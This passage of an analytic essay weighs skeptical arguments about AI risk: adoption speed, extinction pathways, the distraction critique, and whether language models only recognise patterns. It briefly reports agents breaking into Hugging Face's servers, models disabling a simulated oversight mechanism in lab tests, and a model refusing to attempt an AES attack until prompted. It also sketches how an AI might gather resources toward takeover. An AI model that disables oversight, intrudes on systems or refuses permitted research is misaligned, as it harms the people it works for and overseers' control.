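2. People and organizations adopt powerful technologies over decades, and most slowly where mistakes are costly.
3. This gives society time, and many places to intervene.
4. So people can keep control by fairly ordinary means, such as audits, monitoring, limited access and regulation, without first solving alignment.

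Their main precedent is electricity, which did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganize their workers before they gained much from it. AI adoption looks faster, since 40% of American adults were using generative AI by August 2024. But most of them used it rarely, and it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

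They also reject the usual idea of superintelligence. They argue that what matters is power over the world, which people get from their tools, so a fair comparison is between AI and people who have AI to help them. They therefore predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is the most detailed reply to *AI as Normal Technology*. Scott Alexander wrote it for the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon becomes superintelligent by improving itself. He disputes six claims in *AI as Normal Technology*, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that control is enough without alignment, and that society can set "speculative" risks aside. He also argues that it would be surprising if people were already close to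 the best possible forecasters, because human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where doing well in forecasting contests brought no advantage.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, answered that Alexander had missed their point. They had claimed that trained teams with simple computer tools already achieve most of the accuracy possible, because much of the remaining error is chance. They hadn't claimed that evolution made people good at predicting elections. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) argues that the pair's predictions about forecasting and persuasion are now failing. Narayanan and Kapoor deserve credit for making predictions that could fail, but they had also written that it was unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, which may make it hard to agree on when the predictions have failed.

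Skeptical researchers had better answers on the speed of adoption. Much of doctors' use of AI is for chores such as transcribing notes, though people often cite the number of doctors who use it as evidence that it is spreading recklessly. In 2024 about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

I think the two sides are furthest apart on the first premise, though not everyone would consider it a bigger problem than the second. An AI company can use its newest system internally before any hospital or law firm has heard of it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026 did not need society to adopt them first. If a company used such agents to build better ones, slow adoption by factories and hospitals would delay the benefits of AI but might not delay a loss of control.

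Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their guide that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to powerful AI lie largely outside the AI itself. For example, an AI that needs the results of a drug trial has to wait for the trial to finish, however intelligent the AI is. But they conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement.

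The concession was first made in footnotes but has since become more prominent. In July 2026 Narayanan told his audience that the framework was correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurred, for instance through self-improvement, though he said he was not particularly worried about it. In November Kapoor and colleagues announced a new research organization that expects AI to keep improving quickly, and made measuring progress toward self-improvement one of its four main lines of research. They still think human institutions will limit the speed of change. They list alignment as one of several defenses and want resilience, society's ability to absorb shocks, to become central.

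This is an honest way to hold a theory, and it narrows the disagreement considerably. People who worry about AI risk mostly worry about what happens after such a discontinuity, so much of their case is compatible with the view that AI will be normal unless something very abnormal happens.

The most questionable part of the original essay is its treatment of catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, by which Narayanan and Kapoor mean one where the true risk may be zero and more research could tell us. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Astronomers responded by pointing more telescopes at it, and further measurements settled the matter. Narayanan and Kapoor also call for more research to reduce the uncertainty about misalignment, so on this point they are closer to the worriers than the word "speculative"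 suggests.

O'Donovan and colleagues borrowed the "normal technology" label to describe their survey, in which researchers named malicious use, misuse, misinformation and jobs as their greatest worries far more often than existential risk. The label fits those answers, but this doesn't mean the respondents accept the argument behind it. A person can worry most about fraud this year without having any theory of how technologies spread.

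### Nobody has explained how everyone would die

Gary Marcus argues that even if machines were superintelligent, wanted to take over, and nobody managed to unplug them, it would take a further step to get from there to the death of every human being. He believes that machines don't want to take over and won't soon, but that they will probably become superintelligent eventually. He thinks people who predict extinction underrate humanity and know nothing about how wars work. He considers the book by Yudkowsky and Soares the best attempt so far to describe that further step, but found it weak and unconvincing.

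If nobody can describe how AI would cause extinction, an estimate of its probability isn't based on a model. Astronomers calculated their 2% figure for the asteroid from its measured path, but a researcher who says 10% for AI has no comparable measurement. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, makes a related criticism of surveys that ask researchers for such numbers.

The standard reply to requests for a detailed story is an analogy with chess. You can be confident that a grandmaster will beat you without knowing which moves they will play, and if you could predict the moves, you would be a grandmaster too. A superintelligent opponent would likewise find a route that we hadn't thought of. On this view, it is a mistake to ask for a detailed story, because any particular story will be unlikely and somebody will call it science fiction.

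Chess favors this reply, though, because both players start with equal forces. A grandmaster who starts with a king and one pawn will lose to a beginner who has all sixteen pieces and knows how to use a queen. Intelligence does not help much without resources, and an AI would start with no army, no land and no legal rights. So anyone who makes the chess reply has to explain how the AI would get its first resources. People might give AI systems control of money, computers, laboratories and weapons because it is profitable. This is more believable than a sudden war, but it would take time, and Narayanan and Kapoor would say that people could notice and stop.

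Marcus's argument is also narrow, because people could survive an existential catastrophe. Killing the last few million people in remote places would be extremely difficult, but an AI could run the world without doing so. AI could also help people develop weapons. The AAAI report mentions that researchers got a system to design highly toxic molecules by flipping the sign of its objective, so that it sought toxicity instead of avoiding it. No chemical would kill everyone, but the example makes it harder to argue that AI could contribute nothing to a catastrophe.

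Marcus is right that most published probabilities of extinction are guesses. Joseph Carlsmith's six steps at least let readers see where they disagree, but somebody still has to make up a number for each one. This weakness affects low estimates as much as high ones. Someone who rejects an estimate of 10% because it has no model behind it cannot then put the risk at 0.01%, which has none either.

### Would any work be left to do?

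A skeptic who isn't worried about existential risk might still support much safety research. Only two of these arguments could justify doing nothing about the risk now. If human-level AI were centuries away and would work in ways we can't foresee, early research would probably be useless. And if machines could never acquire dangerous goals by accident, there would be no alignment problem to solve. LeCun's positions are weaker than these. His ten-year timeline leaves little time to invent a new field of engineering, and somebody has to design his guardrails and test whether they work.

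The aircraft argument depends even more obviously on safety work. Airliners became safe because engineers worked on safety, not because everyone was confident. Anyone who expects engineers to solve the problem step by step expects them to work on it. The disagreement is over whether they should study only present systems or also prepare for ones that don't exist yet.

Narayanan and Kapoor would change safety work the most. They want better cybersecurity, stronger protection for critical infrastructure, and checks on people who try to buy the materials for biological weapons. These measures would help against criminals as well as a misaligned AI, so they are worth having even if one side is completely wrong. But the two sides disagree about who should have powerful AI. Someone who fears a loss of control may want to limit it to a few people under close supervision, while Narayanan and Kapoor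 think this would concentrate power and make society more fragile. They doubt that compromise will work here, and they are probably right, since a model cannot be both widely available and tightly restricted.

If Marcus is right that the case for AI risk lacks a credible route from a powerful AI to a catastrophe, experts in war, disease and infrastructure could also try to find one, or show that the obvious ones fail.

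Ordinary researchers tended to be uninterested in doing safety work themselves rather than opposed to it. In the AAAI survey, 77% put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of the direct pursuit of AGI. Gates asked 55 interviewees about working on alignment, and 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of those 13 wanted to learn more first or needed a more specific research question or incentives. The others mostly had different priorities or skills, and some wanted to see examples of the problem in existing systems. The interviews took place in early 2022, before the laboratory tests in which models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism.

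## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

Some of the fiercest critics of extinction warnings are very worried about AI because of discrimination, surveillance, bad working conditions and the power of a few companies. They think talk of extinction makes all of these harder to fix.

The pause letter of March 2023 cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known paper by some of these critics. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the letter addressed none of the harms AI was already doing. They named the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft", a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and be accountable for what their products produce. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals,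 such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them.

Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the philosopher Émile Torres have also criticized the ideas behind AGI. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions). In the paper presented on DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they trace the drive to build AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement. Several founders of modern statistics were also eugenicists, but their methods still work. Similarly, even if this history of AGI is right, we can't learn from it whether people could control AGI.

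Gebru and Torres have a better argument about testing. They say engineers can test a system built for a specific job, but nobody can properly test something as undefined as "AGI" for safety. So they ask why anyone should build it, a question many people who fear extinction also ask.

The best-known book-length version of the critique is *The AI Con* (2025), by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna. They begin with a US Senate forum in late 2023, where Senator Chuck Schumer asked the guests for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI destroys humanity. The answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna call this language "a ruse to keep us focused on imaginary scenarios", and contrast it with harms facial recognition had already caused in Detroit. In January 2020, police there arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters because software had matched his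 driver's license photo to footage of a thief. In February 2023, they held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for eleven hours over a stolen car, although the person in the footage was not visibly pregnant.

These cases show that AI already does serious harm. Talk of extinction can hardly have caused them, since both arrests came before the pause letter. The critics complain that such talk makes people less likely to prevent similar cases in the future.

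### Three different claims

People who call extinction talk a distraction may mean any of three things, which need different evidence:

1. It takes public attention. If so, people who hear about extinction should care less about present harms, or the news should cover those harms less.
2. It takes money and regulation. Good evidence would be funders who moved their grants, or lawmakers who dropped protections, because of it.
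3. It serves AI companies by making their products look powerful. We would expect warnings to attract investors or customers, or to help companies avoid rules they dislike.

Any one of these claims could be true without the others. For instance, warnings about extinction might raise a company's value without drawing attention away from the harms of facial recognition.

### Public attention

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, answered AI Impacts' 2023 survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that vague talk of extinction was "a smokescreen" for more urgent issues.

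In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and the third had 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited everyone through the survey platform Prolific and balanced the samples for ideology and gender.

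One group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about existential threats from AI. A second group read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in how they were written.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated AI's "capability" to cause each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realized that this question might mix up how likely an outcome was with how much it would matter, so in the second they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In the third, they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

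The extinction headlines did make people more worried about extinction. They raised the rating of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people, the ratings of immediate harms should have fallen:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
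|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. It needs adjusting because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold three or four of those would look significant by chance.

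Six of the seven effects are the opposite of what the distraction claim predicts, though only the first is statistically significant after the adjustment. The exception is the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, which just missed significance. It would have been real evidence for the critics if it had replicated, but it did not appear in the third and largest experiment.

Participants in the third experiment also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. Oddly, they rated the impact of the two about equally, which suggests that many did not take the question very literally.

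This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. But participants could rate every risk highly, while a senator with limited time has to choose which risks to work on. The first two experiments included rankings too, but the published test of the distraction claim uses the separate ratings. The experiments also can't show whether an editor who runs a story about extinction drops one about a wrongful arrest, because participants responded to headlines that somebody else had chosen.

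*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found that news coverage in 27 countries focused more on present, tangible risks than on superintelligence. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want more public pressure on AI governance, concluded that extinction messages had not produced sustained mobilization, and that people became more concerned when they heard about jobs, relationships and mental health. Talk of extinction therefore doesn't seem to draw much attention away from present harms, though we don't know how much coverage those harms would have had without it.

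### Money and regulation

No survey of the public could settle the second claim, because foundations and legislatures decide where the money goes and what the law is. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, points out that Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. Whether this reduced funding for work on present harms depends on what Open Philanthropy would otherwise have done with the money. Its other big causes include global health and farm animals, so the money might well have gone to farm animals instead.

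Grants to the critics' organizations are more direct evidence. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, after the extinction statement, an increase from about $330,000 to $550,000 a year. Ford's annual support for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, roughly quadrupled between the same dates. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. The critics' organizations might have received even more if nobody had mentioned extinction, but they did not lose their funding.

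Researchers' time is also limited, but safety work had not crowded out ethics work at the twelve conferences that Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They sorted 6,442 papers from 2020 to 2025 by keyword and counted 2,959 purely on ethics, 2,874 purely on safety, and 609 on both. The count leaves out preprints, which may matter because a lot of safety research never goes to a conference.

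The evidence on regulation is mixed. The critics' strongest example is probably the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023, where three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organizers said that other international processes and national governments were better placed to handle bias and misinformation. That is reasonable if those bodies do the work, but it also let the organizers mostly leave bias and misinformation to them.

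Loi and colleagues also report that an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, before he became one of four senators leading Schumer's AI forums. This shows access to lawmakers, but not that present harms got less attention as a result. Schumer asked for everyone's p(doom) at the eighth of the nine forums, and earlier ones had dealt with jobs, elections and privacy.

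President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous models. Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that talk of extinction shifts resources and legislative attention away from present harms, but she called the order quite comprehensive. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025, including both the civil rights provisions and the reporting rules for powerful models. This suggests that people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction both have more to fear from opponents of regulation than from each other.

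### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Loi and colleagues think extinction is a convenient subject for an AI company because the company keeps its profits if AI stays under control, and lost profits won't matter if everyone is dead. Meanwhile, they argue, the company can fund safety research, look responsible, and avoid answering for what its products do now. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, said the pause letter promoted a narrative that benefits the supporters of the Future of Life Institute. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute.

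Critics can point to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who signed the May 2023 statement on extinction but, as Flux noted, also warned that OpenAI would leave Europe if the EU's rules became too burdensome. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Bender and Hanna also cite the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House that summer, which they call "toothless". These examples show that a company leader can warn about extinction while resisting particular regulations, but they don't show that the warnings made resisting easier.

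There is also little evidence that warnings of extinction bring in money. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) broke the distraction argument into premises and checked each one. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, while people were talking about extinction, but they found no evidence that the talk caused the growth. They thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so this is not a neutral verdict, but critics would still need to rule out the simpler explanation. They could start by checking how AI companies' share prices move in the hours after a prominent warning.

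The critics have a stronger case about AGI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points to OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, under which AGI meant AI that could create $100 billion in profits. Promising AGI plainly helps companies raise money, but warning that it may kill people, including investors, is a less obvious way to do so, even if the warning makes the product sound powerful.

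Bender told KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine* that "doomers" and "boosters" are two sides of the same coin, because both say AI is imminent and inevitable. This is true of some company leaders, who say that AI might kill everyone and build it anyway. But it doesn't fit people who ask everyone to stop building it, because they would have no reason to ask if they thought it was inevitable. In the same interview, according to KQED's computer-generated transcript, Hanna said that *AI 2027*'s lead author works at OpenAI. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left the company the year before and refused to sign its non-criticism agreement.

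Even if every warning helped the companies, the danger could still be real, just as burglary is a real danger even though talk about it benefits firms that sell burglar alarms.

### Could people work on both?

Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied to van Erven and others that "the different concerns all add together" as a reason to be careful. Present and future harms do share some causes, such as companies racing to release systems that nobody fully understands. Some remedies would also address both kinds of harm. An auditor looking for racial bias and an auditor looking for deception both need access to the model, and the disclosure that Gebru and colleagues demanded in 2023 would help both.

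Roytburg and Miller similarly point out that ethics researchers who work on transparency and safety researchers who work on interpretability are both trying to find out why a model does what it does. Yet 83% of the collaborations in the network they studied were between researchers in the same field, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields.

Loi and colleagues accept that the two kinds of work could help each other in theory, but argue that they don't in practice because of how longtermists calculate expected value. To use invented numbers, suppose a project has a one in a million chance of preventing extinction, and 10¹⁶ people could live in the future if it succeeds. Its expected value is ten billion lives, more than the number of people now alive. No program against wrongful arrests has an expected value that high, so a funder who reasons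 this way will never fund one.

This is a serious objection to that kind of longtermism, but the case for concern about AI doesn't depend on counting future lives. A 1% chance of killing the eight billion people alive today amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Someone who gave future generations no weight could still want to spend a good deal on preventing those deaths, and also think that people have a right not to be arrested by mistake.

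Some conflicts would remain. Narayanan and Kapoor object to limiting powerful AI to a few closely supervised companies because that would concentrate power, and Gebru and colleagues would probably agree.

None of these critics supports the claim that AI researchers are not worried. One researcher who answered the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues wrote, "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself", but the rest of the answer was about what criminals, armies and "profit-hungry corporations" would do with much stupider AI. Quoting only the first part would make the researcher sound unworried. People make the same mistake when they cite Gebru or Bender as experts who think AI is nothing to worry about.

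## Are language models only pattern recognizers, and would that make them safe?

Emily Bender and her co-authors also coined a phrase that people often use to dismiss AI risk, "stochastic parrots". Like "glorified autocomplete", it implies that a language model is only a pattern recognizer, which reproduces statistical regularities in text without understanding or reasoning. Many people conclude that such a system could never be dangerous. They may be wrong about what language models do, and even if they are right, the conclusion may not follow.

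### Predicting the next word

A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in some text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Suppose the text is "She boiled the kettle and made a cup of", and the model gives "tea" 60%, "coffee" 30% and "soup" 1%. The training program then calculates a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next in the original text. The penalty is −ln 0.6, or about 0.5, if that word was "tea", and −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, if it was "soup". The program changes the network's numbers very slightly in a direction that would have reduced the penalty, then repeats the process on more text.

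After trillions of these corrections, the model can write. It picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If it has a 60% chance of picking "tea" and follows "tea" with "and" 20% of the time, it has a 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% chance of writing "tea and".

Language models learn by predicting the next word, but this describes their task and not how they do it. A network could learn to complete "17 × 24 =" by memorizing the answer. But no network is big enough to memorize every product of two ten-digit numbers, so one that predicted those well would have to be calculating somehow. Training might produce a real method of calculation or a set of shortcuts that usually work, and nobody can tell which from the task alone.

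Companies then train the model further with rewards. The model writes many answers to a question, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the tokens in the high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of math problem in 2 attempts out of 100. Training rewards those two, and after many rounds the model might solve 60 out of 100, without any new human text to learn from. Its probabilities now reflect what scores well, and are no longer an estimate of what a human author would write next. The model still produces one token at a time, but "it just predicts the next word" leaves out much of how it came to choose that word. Rewards also raise the problem from the first section, that developers may be rewarding a stand-in for what they want.

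### The octopus and the parrot

Bender and Alexander Koller used a thought experiment to make the philosophical case in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

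The octopus handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it can reply that it's a cool idea, because B used to say that sort of thing. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help, because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is. Bender and Koller argue that meaning is a relation between words and something outside language, such as what a speaker is trying to communicate, and that a system can't learn this relation from words alone.

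Bender and Koller also gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and its answers were useless. Later models, trained on a great deal of text about both bears and sticks, answer such questions sensibly. Bender and Koller could reply that an octopus with access to more text still doesn't know what a bear is. That may be true, but then their argument can't be used to predict anything the octopus will fail to do. If the octopus's advice saves A's life, its ignorance of what a bear is may interest philosophers but has little practical importance for A.

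In a 2022 survey, language researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some nontrivial sense. The argument also applies less directly to many newer models, which learn from images as well as text, and can run programs and receive the results.

A year later, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using information about how they combine but not about what they mean. The word "haphazardly" is harder to defend now. But people who quote the paper for reassurance seem to miss the word "dangers" in its title. Bender, Timnit Gebru and their colleagues worried that fluent text would mislead readers, who can't help imagining an author who means it, even when there isn't one. They argued that a model's lack of understanding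 is one of the reasons it can do harm.

### Marcus and Apple's puzzles

Gary Marcus makes a different complaint, about competence. In the late 1990s he trained small neural networks to copy binary numbers, but showed them only even ones, which end in 0. When he gave them an odd number such as 1111, they typically returned 1110. A person would have seen that the rule was to copy the number, but the networks had learned that the last digit is always 0, as it was in every training example. Marcus has argued ever since that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training data and fail, sometimes absurdly, on cases that don't.

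Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis found many absurd errors in GPT-3's answers in 2020. They gave it a story in which you pour a teaspoon of grape juice into your cranberry juice, and it continued the story by having you drink the mixture and die. Newer models don't make this mistake. Marcus usually responds that fixing famous examples doesn't fix the underlying weakness. That is reasonable, but it makes it hard to say what a model would have to do to prove him wrong.

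The best-known recent test of this complaint is *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They tested "reasoning models", which write out a long chain of working before they answer. A model may already have seen the answers to ordinary math benchmarks, so the team used four puzzles whose difficulty they could increase in small steps. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three discs take 7 moves and ten take 1,023. The rules stay the same as discs are added, and a program can check every move.

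Ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on easy puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both kinds failed completely on hard ones. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed, those models also began to write less working, though they were well below their output limit. Even when given the correct algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, they failed at about the same number of discs. One model typically made about 100 moves in the ten-disc version before its first mistake, but only about four in a river-crossing puzzle that takes eleven in all. The Apple team suspected that its training data contained fewer examples of river crossings.

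Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, with the language model Claude Opus as his co-author. The larger river crossings, with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, have no solution, so Apple had marked models wrong for not solving impossible puzzles. For the largest Hanoi puzzles, the list of moves was too long for the models' output limit. When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the solution for fifteen discs, several models wrote one that worked. He later said that his reply had begun as a joke and contained errors, but the point about the impossible puzzles is correct.

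The length limit doesn't explain all of the models' failures. If each move takes ten tokens, fifteen discs need more than 300,000 tokens, far more than the models could write. But ten discs need only about 10,000, and the models failed at that size too. Marcus thought the Apple result was devastating, since a computer program could solve the puzzle in the 1950s. He asked why anyone would trust a machine that can't carry out a procedure it has just read.

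Apple's Tower of Hanoi test is a good test of reliability, but its result is much weaker evidence that the models don't reason. A person who can explain the puzzle perfectly, and could write a program to solve it, would probably also make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves done without a board. Apple also tested only models available in early 2025.

### Looking inside the networks

All these tests measure only what models write, and a good enough collection of shortcuts could produce the same text as reasoning. Researchers can also study what happens inside the models.

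Kenneth Li and colleagues did this for a small network in *Emergent World Representations* (2023). They trained it on millions of lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it a board or the rules. It learned only to predict a next move, and its predictions were legal about 99.99% of the time. The researchers could then read the contents of each square from the network's internal activity. To check that the network was using this information, they altered the activity to represent a flipped disc, and its predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. Rather like the octopus, the network had started with only sequences of symbols, and it had built something that worked like a picture of the game.

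Othello has only 64 squares and a few rules, so this doesn't show that larger models have an accurate picture of the world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues found a counterexample of the kind Marcus would have predicted. They trained a network on taxi routes in New York, and it gave almost perfect directions. But the map they reconstructed from its answers included streets that don't exist, and when they closed 1% of the streets, the network's accuracy fell to about two-thirds.

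In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced the steps inside a full-sized language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and reported them in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model could have memorized the answer, but they found that it first activated a representation of Texas and then used that to get to Austin. When they replaced the representation of Texas with one of California, the answer changed to Sacramento.

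The researchers also asked the model to finish a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it". Before starting the second line, the model had already activated "rabbit" as a possible ending, and it then wrote a line ending in that word. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", it wrote a different line ending in "habit". The model still produced one token at a time, but the ending it had planned influenced the tokens that came before it. This is a small amount of planning, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that the model never plans beyond the next word.

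Other findings fit better with the view that language models are only pattern recognizers. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the rough size of the answer along one path, worked out the last digit along another, and combined the two. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as a school textbook would. That explanation followed a pattern in human writing and did not describe what the model had done. The researchers also said that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the clear examples may not be typical.

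The inside of a language model therefore seems to hold some real reasoning, some shortcuts, and a great deal that nobody has deciphered.

### Three results from 2026

In the second half of 2026, language models solved several problems that nobody had solved before. A model that can only rearrange what it has read should struggle with such problems.

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove that a message is authentic, designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US government standard and had come through two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack in about 60 hours, for about $100,000. The person supervising it had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave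 advice on things like keeping track of ideas.

Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's underlying mathematics would make an attack possible if someone could find it efficiently, but they had not settled whether anyone could. Two copies of the model worked on the idea. One abandoned it as infeasible, the other found a way to make it work, and they exchanged messages until they agreed. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of steps in an attack fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break, and nobody was using HAWK yet. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) acknowledged the weakness, though the university's own staff had helped design the scheme.

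Even if language models only recombine known ideas, they can break a cryptographic scheme that specialists thought was sound, as one did with HAWK. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that the attack contains no fundamentally new mathematics. It extends well-known tools, which the model applied more thoroughly than anyone had before. Someone who thinks models only recombine can cite this as confirmation, but the experts who reviewed HAWK had the same tools and two years to find the attack.

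In its work on a second cipher, AES, the model first repeated a standard opinion and then produced a new result. When asked to improve on the best attacks against a weakened version of AES, it refused to try, saying there was nothing easy to find in such a well-studied cipher. The researcher told it that models tend to think the problem is impossible and need prompting. Some days later it had an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, though still far too slow to use.

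A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to reconcile with the view that language models only recognize patterns. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how closely the prime numbers follow their expected frequency. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The proof is 17 million lines long.

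A system that produces plausible text without reasoning should be especially bad at this, because one plausible but wrong step ruins a proof. Yann LeCun's formula for accumulating errors doesn't apply here, because it assumes that errors can't be fixed, whereas Lean rejects a wrong step and the model can try again. If errors couldn't be fixed and each line had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance that all 17 million lines were right would be about 1 in 24 million.

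*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof a day later. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, and dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement exactly. Several proof checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false one.

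*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length Alpöge's account of how much Claude contributed to the proof. By his account, Alpöge planned to combine two quite different ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to the right analogous situation. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof derives from the mathematician Sergei Stepanov's argument for a related problem, which relies on something like differentiation. This has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers, and Claude suggested a substitute that Alpöge thought would astonish mathematicians. Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude, so he is not a neutral judge of its share of the credit, though the proof doesn't depend on his judgment.

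Claude could not have copied the proof from its training data, because no proof existed. (Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, has a 940-page draft of a different argument, written without AI, which he says is far from ready.) Whether Claude went beyond recombination depends on what counts as recombination. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Terence Tao said in March that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between previously unconnected areas. A new connection between old areas is a recombination, but mathematicians consider such connections some of their best work, so it is hard to defend calling them "mere" recombination.

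De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that a real proof has to give people insight, and that this one has not. They have a point about mathematics. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a prominent advocate of computer-checked proof, as saying that for now "we don't even know why the theorem is true". But their objection to the proof's value is no reason to think less of the ability that produced it. Anyone thinking about safety will find it worrying that a machine did something correct and important that nobody yet understands. Norbert Wiener argued in 1960 that a machine might finish its task long before people understood what it was doing.

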